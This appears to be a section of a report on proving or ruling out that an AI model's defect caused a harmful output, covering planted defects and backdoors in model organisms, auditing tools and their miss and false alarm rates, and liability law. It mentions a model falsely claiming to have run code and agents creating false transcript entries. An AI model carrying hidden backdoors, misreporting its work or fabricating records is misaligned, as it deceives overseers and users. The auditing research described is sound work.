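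Planting a defect can also make it unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting often damages a model's general abilities. Across 19 models, a tool that translates activations into likely words worked better on the less damaged ones, with a correlation of 0.76 between the tool's success and the models' general knowledge. They also planted biases in medical models, including one towards lower doses for Asian patients, and found that the model's condition affected how well auditors recovered the bias. If the chatbot's maker plants the pounds rule in copies of a sound model, it should therefore check that the copies otherwise still work well.

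*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. For many such cases, an AI agent had to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three kinds of tool that read activations did not improve the agent's predictions, although all three had helped auditors find planted behaviours.

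Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk often shows up as a concept that is out of place in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where it looks unremarkable. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool explicitly linked them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The study excluded methods that alter activations, such as patching, so it doesn't show that those would fail too.

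A different test has had some success with natural behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a small share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden form of the behaviour should learn it more readily than one that doesn't. The test distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matched controls, which ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do.

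The test also worked on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the adjustable weights trained, the model reached 64% of the level that full fine-tuning produced. For two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model, the figure was 0%. The chatbot's maker could run this test with examples of the pounds mistake, even without knowing which wording triggers the rule. But Kane and colleagues have not compared the test with other methods in a realistic audit, and training too many or too few weights hides the difference.

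### Methods that accuse sound models

A method that flags every model never misses a defect, but it is useless. In the example at the start of this section, the method correctly attributes 210 incidents to the rule and wrongly attributes 70, so 75% of its attributions to the rule are correct. If the rule had caused only 5% of the incidents, the method would make 35 correct attributions and 95 false ones, and only 27% would be correct.

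In the first phase of the sandbagging game, experienced auditors accused every sound model. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, the auditor also found warning signs in the benign models, but not enough to call them saboteurs. AuditBench included a tool meant to make models more honest. The tool often led them to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads, so its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

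AuditBench doesn't provide a false alarm rate, because every model in it had a planted behaviour and the investigator wasn't penalised for wrong guesses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents that would require auditors to report detection and false alarm rates "together or not at all". This rule is sensible for both model makers and their critics, since either side could otherwise quote only the rate that helps it.

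### When several clean findings add up

A maker often presents several clean findings at once. If the tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. A clean finding from a test with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate divides the odds by three, so three such findings divide them by 27 and lower the probability from 30% to 1.6%.

Tests that share a blind spot add much less. Suppose no test can detect 20% of such defects, perhaps because backup components hide them, and each test finds 87.5% of the rest, so each still finds 70% overall. Suppose also that every test gives a false alarm on the same 10% of sound cases.

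| Number of clean findings | Independent tests | Tests with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 8.7% |

The probability never falls below about 8.7%, however many such tests the maker adds. Adding one independent test with the same error rates would lower it to about 3%. *Who Audits Whom* describes the same pattern for AI auditors built on the same underlying model. In its calculations, the chance that they all miss a fault levels off as more are added, but an auditor built on a different model could lower it further. Auditors built on different models aren't quite independent either, since the models may have learned from similar data.

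Two ablations of the same component can both miss its effect if self-repair hides it. A person and an automated monitor reading the same chain of thought may both miss the defect if the model's reasoning is misleading. An ablation and the fine-tuning test of Kane and colleagues are more likely to fail for different reasons.

The maker can check whether the two tests miss the same defects by running both on the same planted cases. If each test misses 30% of the defects and the misses are independent, both will miss about 9 in 100. With the blind spot in the table, both will miss about 21. The maker can't tell the difference from agreement on real cases. In *Automating ML for Science*, three auditors judged 40 ordinary runs, and all 120 verdicts were clean. This could happen if the runs were honest or if the auditors shared a blind spot.

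### What a negative report should state

A null result supports only a weak claim if the miss rate hasn't been measured. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) set out a standard for evidence about models' explanations of their own answers. When a model explains an answer, it might draw on whatever caused the answer or construct a plausible reason afterwards.

Eftekharizadeh studied a case with a known cause by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of their explanations. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether information about the expert's choice still influenced the explanation inside the network.

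The standard requires a control that keeps as much of the intervention as possible but removes the information under test. In one experiment, copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the measured output by 0.194, while copying them from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option moved it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of what they represented.

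In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that identified the expert's choice very accurately. Altering the activations along this direction had a small effect, which was larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. None of the three models met the standard. A fourth model met it on one measure, but the intervention changed its activations roughly three to twelve times as much as the controls did, which might explain the result.

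Eftekharizadeh does not conclude that the explanations ignored the expert. Information could have travelled through untested components or in a form the experiments could not detect. One test had also failed an advance check of its sensitivity. The verdict is therefore only "not established" for the routes examined.

This caution fits Bayes' rule. The study had no model whose explanations were known to use the expert's choice, so nobody could measure how often the tests would miss such a use. The chatbot's maker can measure its own tests' miss rate by planting the pounds rule in copies of a sound model. If that rate is low and the planted rule resembles the real one, a null result can support the claim that the rule probably did not cause the output, not just that nobody has shown that it did.

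Eftekharizadeh's standard and the experiments with planted defects suggest what the maker should state in its report:

- The defect tested for: for example, that the chatbot treats weights in pounds as kilograms, with the exact model version and prompt.
- The smallest effect the test could detect: for example, a change of 0.2 logits in the lead of "330" over "150". The maker should also give the size of the change it made to the activations, and compare it with the change in the controls.
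- Positive controls: what happened when the maker used the same procedure on copies with the planted rule, and how it planted the rule.
- The miss rate on known cases, with the number of cases and the false alarm rate. If the maker missed 3 of 40 planted rules and raised 2 false alarms in 40 sound copies, a null result would lower a 30% probability to about 3%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 20%, which would leave about 8%.
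- What the maker did not test: other defects, other wordings of the prompt, and components or stages of training outside the investigation.

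## What courts require of a claim that a product was not the cause

In most civil lawsuits, the injured person has to prove causation. If that proof falls short, the maker wins without having to show even that a defect probably did not cause the output.

### Who has to prove what

Civil courts in England and the United States treat a fact as proved if it is more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities in England and the preponderance of the evidence in the United States. If the evidence shows a 40% probability that the pounds rule caused the 330 mg answer, the child's family loses, even though the rule would be the cause in 40 of every 100 such cases.

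A court doesn't have to decide what caused a loss. In 1976 a cargo ship, the Popi M, sank in calm water, and its owners claimed on their insurance, blaming a collision with a submarine that nobody had seen. The insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought the submarine very improbable but found the insurers' explanation even harder to accept, so the owners won. In *Rhesa Shipping v Edmunds* (1985), the House of Lords reversed the decision. The owners had to prove the cause, and the weakness of the insurers' explanation did not make a collision with a submarine probable. An insurer can likewise dispute a claim over an AI system without proving what caused the loss.

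A judgment for the maker may mean only that the claimant did not show causation. A maker that later cites the judgment as proof that its model was sound overstates the result.

Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to the defendant. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so the Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. A court might extend this rule to a model's maker and the supplier of its harness, but only if both had been at fault. The table shows how much the burden matters when the court has no other evidence about the cause.

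| What the maker can support | If the claimant must prove causation | If the court presumes causation |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence found | Maker wins | Maker loses |
| Not shown | Maker wins | Maker loses |
| Improbable | Maker wins | Maker wins if the probability is low enough for that court |
| Excluded | Maker wins | Maker wins |

Even proof that the output would have appeared without the defect may not be a complete defence. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each of two causes as a factual cause if either alone would have been enough. In the invoice case, a court that follows it could hold the backdoor's maker responsible even though the hostile email alone would have produced the same payment.

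### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

American courts can also let a jury infer a legal defect that nobody has identified. Under the *Restatement*'s volume on product liability, the jury may do so if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and did not result solely from other causes. If a new car's brakes fail on its first drive, the owner does not have to find the broken part.

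One wrong dose from a chatbot is a less obvious malfunction, because language models make some mistakes even when they work as their makers intended. Resampling could help the family by showing that the error was not a rare result of random sampling, for example if the chatbot answers 330 mg in 90% of runs of the nurse's prompt. The word "solely" also limits the maker's reply, because evidence that a misleading leaflet contributed to the answer does not show that it was the only cause.

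The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted similar reasoning in two rulings described in Mondaq's *Defective by design*. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the court held that a device could count as defective, without proof that it was itself faulty, if its product group had a significantly higher failure rate than normal. In 2017 the court allowed national courts to infer both a vaccine's defect and its role in an illness from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

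The pacemaker reasoning fits language models unusually well because every copy of a model has the same weights, while two pacemakers from the same factory may differ. A defect in one copy of a model is therefore in all of them, but the family would still have to link that defect to this child's dose.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old law still covers earlier ones. The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. The child could therefore claim under it, but the company that paid the fraudulent invoice could not.

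The claimant starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is legally defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the claimant makes a plausible claim and asks for the maker's evidence, the court orders the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present technical material in an understandable form.

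For the hospital's chatbot, such evidence could include logs of the nurse's request, earlier complaints about weights in pounds, and the results of the maker's ablations. It is less clear whether a court could order new experiments. A maker that has never resampled the nurse's prompt has no results to disclose, so the family's expert would need access to the model.

Under the directive, a court presumes some facts in the claimant's favour:

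| What the court presumes | Conditions |
|---|---|
| A legal defect | The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, or the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage |
| The causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect |
| The defect, the causal link or both | Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, but shows that they are likely |

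A family that has to explain how a neural network works internally has a good argument that the difficulty is excessive. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, but the presumption stands if the maker's tests are inconclusive.

A manufacturer may also remain liable after showing that something other than the model caused the error. It is liable for defective components that it integrated into its product or allowed someone else to integrate, so a company that sells the model and the harness together as a dosing tool gains nothing by proving that the harness produced the error. An outsider's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability either, so an attacker's hidden instruction is no excuse if a legal defect in the product was also a cause. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the manufacturer's liability.

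The distinction between model and harness matters when different companies supplied them. The developer of a defective model is liable if the model, as a component within the product manufacturer's control, made the whole product defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the larger product or in the instructions that product's manufacturer gave the developer. If both companies are liable, the family can recover from either, and the companies can then argue over who ultimately pays. Tests that separate the model from the harness may matter more in the dispute between the companies than in the family's claim.

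### What a rebuttal based on interpretability would have to show

The maker first has to direct its tests at the legal defect that the court has found or presumed. Suppose the court describes that defect as the chatbot giving dangerous doses when a patient's weight is in pounds. Proving that a particular group of neurons played no part in the answer would not rebut the claim, because the chatbot still gave a dangerous dose for a weight in pounds. Interpretability evidence is directly relevant only if the alleged legal defect is a specific property of the model's weights, such as a backdoor or a particular learned rule.

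The evidence must also be strong enough to overcome the presumption. Suppose the claimant's evidence gives a 60% probability that the pounds rule was the cause. A null result from the earlier method that missed 3 of 40 planted rules would lower that probability to about 11%. If the maker's method performed only as well as AuditBench's chat-only AI investigator, with a 10% false alarm rate, the probability would fall only to 52%, and the family would still win on the balance of probabilities.

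The directive's articles don't set a standard of proof for the maker's rebuttal. An English-style standard would require the maker to show that causation was less likely than not. A German judge ordinarily must be firmly convinced that a fact is true, and German procedure requires proof of the opposite to defeat a statutory presumption. An 11% probability of causation might therefore be low enough under the English-style standard but too high in Germany.

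A maker that blames someone else's modification avoids the usual difficulty of specifying a model without the defect, because the original weights still exist. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the chatbot without the maker's involvement, and the chatbot then gives the wrong dose. The maker can run the original and modified versions on the nurse's prompt, with the same software and the same random draws. If only the modified version answers 330 mg, the hospital's change was necessary for the error. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

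The directive also lets a maker escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the legal defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. A maker using this defence might point out how often auditors miss defects, but the same miss rates weaken any claim that it searched for the defect and found nothing. Countries may restrict or remove this defence.

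### Which countries have adopted the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In June, about a third of them had draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament scheduled a vote on its bill for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed it (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). From 9 December, the German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

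Austria is late in adopting the directive. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November and that the government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. A directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties until a country has adopted it, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. An Austrian family harmed by a new chatbot might therefore not benefit from the presumptions, while a German family would.

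### Getting an expert's tests into an American court

A maker that relies on the claimant's failure to prove the case needs no expert. If it wants to tell a jury that its tests ruled out the pounds rule, it must meet Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

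A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party must show that all this is more likely than not. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating these questions as matters of evidentiary weight for the jury, instead of deciding them first.

Courts judge a method's reliability using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a Supreme Court case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. The factors are a guide, and a judge may give some more weight than others.

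| *Daubert* factor | Activation patching and ablation | Training-data attribution | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | Yes, on copies with planted defects | Yes, by retraining, but seldom for large pre-training runs | Yes, if they have the model and the records |
| Peer review and publication | A large literature, mostly about finding causes | A large literature, with sharp disagreements | Less on incidents, much of it from developers and institutes |
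| Known error rate | No general rate, and self-repair varies by prompt | High accuracy in some small or fine-tuned models, but little testing of scores near zero | Sampling error is easy to calculate, but errors from an unrealistic re-run are not |
| Standards for carrying it out | Published advice, with many choices left to the analyst | Common benchmarks, but no agreed method for a lawsuit | Ordinary statistics, but no agreed rules for edits or restart points |
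| General acceptance | Widely used to find causes, not to rule them out | Disputed for large models | Strong for comparing rates, weaker for explaining one event |

Resampling meets these requirements best because a judge can follow the experiment, the claimant's expert can repeat it, and its statistics are those of any comparison of two rates. The claimant would instead attack the reconstruction, for example by showing that the maker used a different version of the model or a form that dropped the unit.

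Patching and ablation do worst on error rates, because any error rate for them would come from tests on deliberately planted defects. Training-data attribution would mainly help a maker whose suspect data was used in fine-tuning.

The hardest requirement for all three to meet may be reliable application to the facts of the case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. A judge could therefore let an engineer testify that ablating a component left the answer at 330 mg, but exclude the engineer's opinion that the model was not at fault if the experiment did not adequately support it.

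The developers' own publications would also help a claimant. If an expert used a tool that translates activations into text to conclude that a model defect did not cause the output, the claimant's lawyer could quote Anthropic's warning about the reliability of such tools.

### Evidence that AI systems produce

Some of the maker's evidence may come from an AI system. An AI agent might search a million transcripts for signs of the defect, or a natural language autoencoder might describe the model's activations. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks existing rules already require experts to show that the AI tools they use are reliable, but he sees a gap when a non-expert witness repeats an AI system's conclusion (reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

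Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to such evidence. It would cover an AI auditor's clean report that a maker submitted without an expert. It would not exclude the nurse's 330 mg answer, because the family would offer that answer as part of what happened, not as an opinion about the right dose.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. After a mixed public response, the advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend it and planned to consult technology experts on a new draft. The committee that oversees it also declined to act in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys,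 Judges Protest* said officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The committee's draft is still a useful guide to what judges may ask under Rule 702. Under the notes that Furman attached, a judge would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it, and whether the other side had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable, though the party may overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. For an AI auditor, the relevant error rates would be its miss rate and false alarm rate on known cases.

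The committee also has a working draft of a deepfake rule, which might apply to an agent's records. A party that challenges an item as an AI fabrication would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text, so it could arguably reach the false transcript entries that agents created at OpenAI. In October, Brinsa (2026) noted in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that most of the proposed warning signs concern an item's history and circumstances rather than its appearance. In an AI incident, the company accused of causing the harm may hold that history.

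### Ruling out the alternatives

Doctors who testify about the cause of an illness often use differential etiology. They list the plausible causes, rule out those the evidence contradicts, and conclude that the most likely remaining one was responsible. Many American courts accept this method if the expert has a sound reason for including the suspected cause and for dismissing the others.

The family's expert could list the pounds rule, a misleading leaflet and a faulty dose table in the harness as possible causes. If the logs show that the chatbot retrieved no leaflet and the harness used no table, only the rule remains. But many errors by language models have no known cause. Suppose the rule causes 30 of 100 similar wrong doses, leaflets and tables cause another 30, and nobody can explain the other 40. After ruling out leaflets and tables, the rule accounts for 30 of the remaining 70, or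 43%, which is too low for the family to win.

American courts have faced this problem in cases about what caused a disease. In *Tamraz v. Lincoln Electric* (2010), a federal appeals court overturned a verdict for a welder because his doctor had speculated that manganese fumes caused his disease, which often has no known cause.

Unexplained errors limit the maker's argument too. If its engineers rule out the pounds rule in the same case, 40 of the 70 remaining wrong doses still have no explanation. Some of those may come from other defects in the weights, so ruling out that rule doesn't make the harness or the prompt the likely cause.

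### The doubling-of-risk rule

When *Daubert* returned to a lower court in 1995, the judges required the claimants to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk of the birth defects. If a risk only doubles, half the cases would have happened anyway.

Some courts treat a doubled risk as a firm threshold, and others treat it as one piece of evidence. A firm threshold can leave many injured people without a remedy. Suppose the pounds rule raises the rate of wrong doses from 1% to 1.9% and never prevents one. Of 10,000 patients, 190 get a wrong dose, and the rule causes 90 of these. The chance that the rule caused any particular patient's wrong dose is 47%, so without other evidence all 190 would lose, including the 90 whose wrong doses the defect caused.

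The threshold can also favor the maker, because it assumes that the defect never prevents the output. In the earlier example of two samplers, the rule exactly doubled the rate of 330 mg answers, so a family relying on the rates alone would narrowly fail, even though with one of the samplers every 330 mg answer depended on the rule. A claimant should ask the maker to disclose which sampler it used and any record of the random draws, because this information could decide the case.

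### Toyota's throttle software

Courts have already dealt with software that nobody could prove had failed on the day in question. After drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, the US government asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle system. NASA reported in 2011 that it had found no proof of an electronic cause, but warned that this did not vindicate the system, because no reasonable amount of testing could prove that such complex electronics and software were free of errors.

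NASA reported that it had found no proof that electronics caused unintended high-speed acceleration. The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, presented this as proof that they did not, announcing that there was "no electronic-based cause" for it.

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma when it sped off an exit road and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an embedded software expert who had studied Toyota's source code, testified at the 2013 trial that corrupting a single bit of memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open and disabling some of the safety checks that ran in the same task. Tests on a car supported this. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the processor's memory could detect and correct such errors.

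Barr could not show that a memory bit had changed in Bookout's car, since restarting the engine would have erased the evidence. The claimants relied on his account of how the software could fail, together with skid marks that supported Bookout's story that she had tried to stop. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

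That month a federal judge in California also let Barr testify in another case, *St. John v. Toyota*, and refused to end it before trial. The claimant could not identify the exact error in the software, but the judge held that a jury could infer from the evidence that a defect had caused the crash. Toyota won other trials, so a plausible fault in the code did not guarantee a verdict against the company.

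NASA's null result therefore did not protect Toyota, for reasons that would also apply to the chatbot's maker. The claimants' expert, Barr, had longer access to the code and pointed to a mechanism that NASA had discounted because of a mistaken assumption. But Barr could trace how one task depended on another by reading instructions that programmers had written. An expert examining a neural network has no such instructions to read, and so would find it harder to show a jury how the pounds rule leads to the wrong dose.

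### The Post Office's accounting software

In Britain, Post Office branch managers lost their businesses, and some went to prison, because courts trusted Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system that showed shortfalls in their accounts. Prosecutors treated these shortfalls as evidence of theft or false accounting, and courts convicted more than 900 people over about 16 years.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence otherwise. A branch manager who disputed a shortfall therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records that might have contained it.

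In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), brought by more than 500 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that the earlier version of Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely. The judge rejected a calculation by the Post Office's expert that errors in Horizon were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses, because it relied on unsupported assumptions. A maker who divides a small number of known errors by a very large number of uses risks the same objection, since the result depends on how many errors went unnoticed, and people who complain are not a random sample of users.

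The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption of reliability in criminal cases.

The presumption had turned a lack of evidence about faults into evidence that there were none. It favoured the organisation that held the records. Under the European directive, by contrast, a company that withholds relevant evidence faces a presumption that its product is defective. That gives the better-informed party a reason to look for the error and disclose what it finds.

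### Lawsuits over chatbots

Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026. On 1 June, Florida became the first US state to sue the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. Courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them.

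In an early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the company behind Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The company later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, shows how each side argues causation. The parents of a 16-year-old say that ChatGPT encouraged and helped him end his life, and that OpenAI had weakened its rules on how the model should respond to talk of suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death, citing his earlier suicidal thoughts, his violations of its terms of use, and more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT had told him to seek help. Defendants in such cases can also invoke the traditional rule, which has many exceptions,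 that suicide is a separate act that breaks the causal chain.

Most of that dispute is about whether the output caused the death. The parties have the messages, so they don't need interpretability to establish what the chatbot wrote. Interpretability could help show whether the alleged defect caused the output, but no court appears to have received patching, training-data attribution or resampling as evidence in one of these cases yet.

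Resampling would be the easiest method to introduce. An expert could return to one of the recorded messages, restore the stricter rules, rerun the model repeatedly, and count how often it still gave the harmful reply. This would test the effect of the rules on that reply, but it couldn't reconstruct months of conversation, because the user would have responded differently to a different reply, and no one can know what they would have written.

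### Reporting breach and causation separately

Whether OpenAI weakened its rules is a separate question from whether this changed what happened, and a company could be at fault on the first and still win on the second. *AUDITA* proposes that investigators of AI agents report their findings under the four headings of negligence law: whether a party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach changed the outcome, and what harm resulted.

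In the hospital case, the maker may have breached a duty to test its chatbot with weights in pounds. If it did, but the 330 mg came from a dose table the hospital supplied, a report in this form would record the breach and state that it did not cause the wrong dose. An investigator who can name only one culprit has to leave out one of these facts.

The separation also shows how much culpability depends on the choice of duty. In *AUDITA*'s experiments, changing the standard of conduct while holding the causal facts constant changed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. In a group of AI agents that solved mathematics problems together, 95–98% of the harmful outcomes were caused jointly by an agent that made a mistake and another whose job was to combine the answers correctly. A model and a harness with a duty to check the model's doses could easily be joint causes in the same way.

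Single-culprit methods also perform poorly when nobody is to blame. In a test on 300 simulated accidents without a culprit, language models identified one every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none", while *AUDITA* identified none.

For redundant causes, its test usually agrees with the NESS test, which lawyers already know. Under the NESS test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The backdoor in the invoice case meets this test because the backdoor and the trigger phrase were together enough to produce "Payment approved", and the phrase alone was not. The hostile instruction meets it in the same way. A maker therefore can't use the instruction to deny that the backdoor was a cause.

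These results depend on strong assumptions. All influence between the agents must pass through the recorded channel, nobody may steal the agents' message-signing keys, and exact replay requires fixed weights and deterministic software. If the investigator can't hold a commercial model fixed in this way, the replays give only statistical support. *AUDITA* also examines what each agent did, not what happened inside it, so finding that the chatbot caused the wrong dose would not show whether the pounds rule was responsible.

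Negligence law suits the four headings better than strict product liability does, because a maker can be strictly liable without breaching any duty. A court applying the European directive could make a similar division by recording the legal defect and the causal link as separate findings and stating whether the claimant proved each one or the court presumed it. Readers could then tell whether a maker lost because the evidence showed that its product caused the harm or because the maker could not rebut a presumption that it did.
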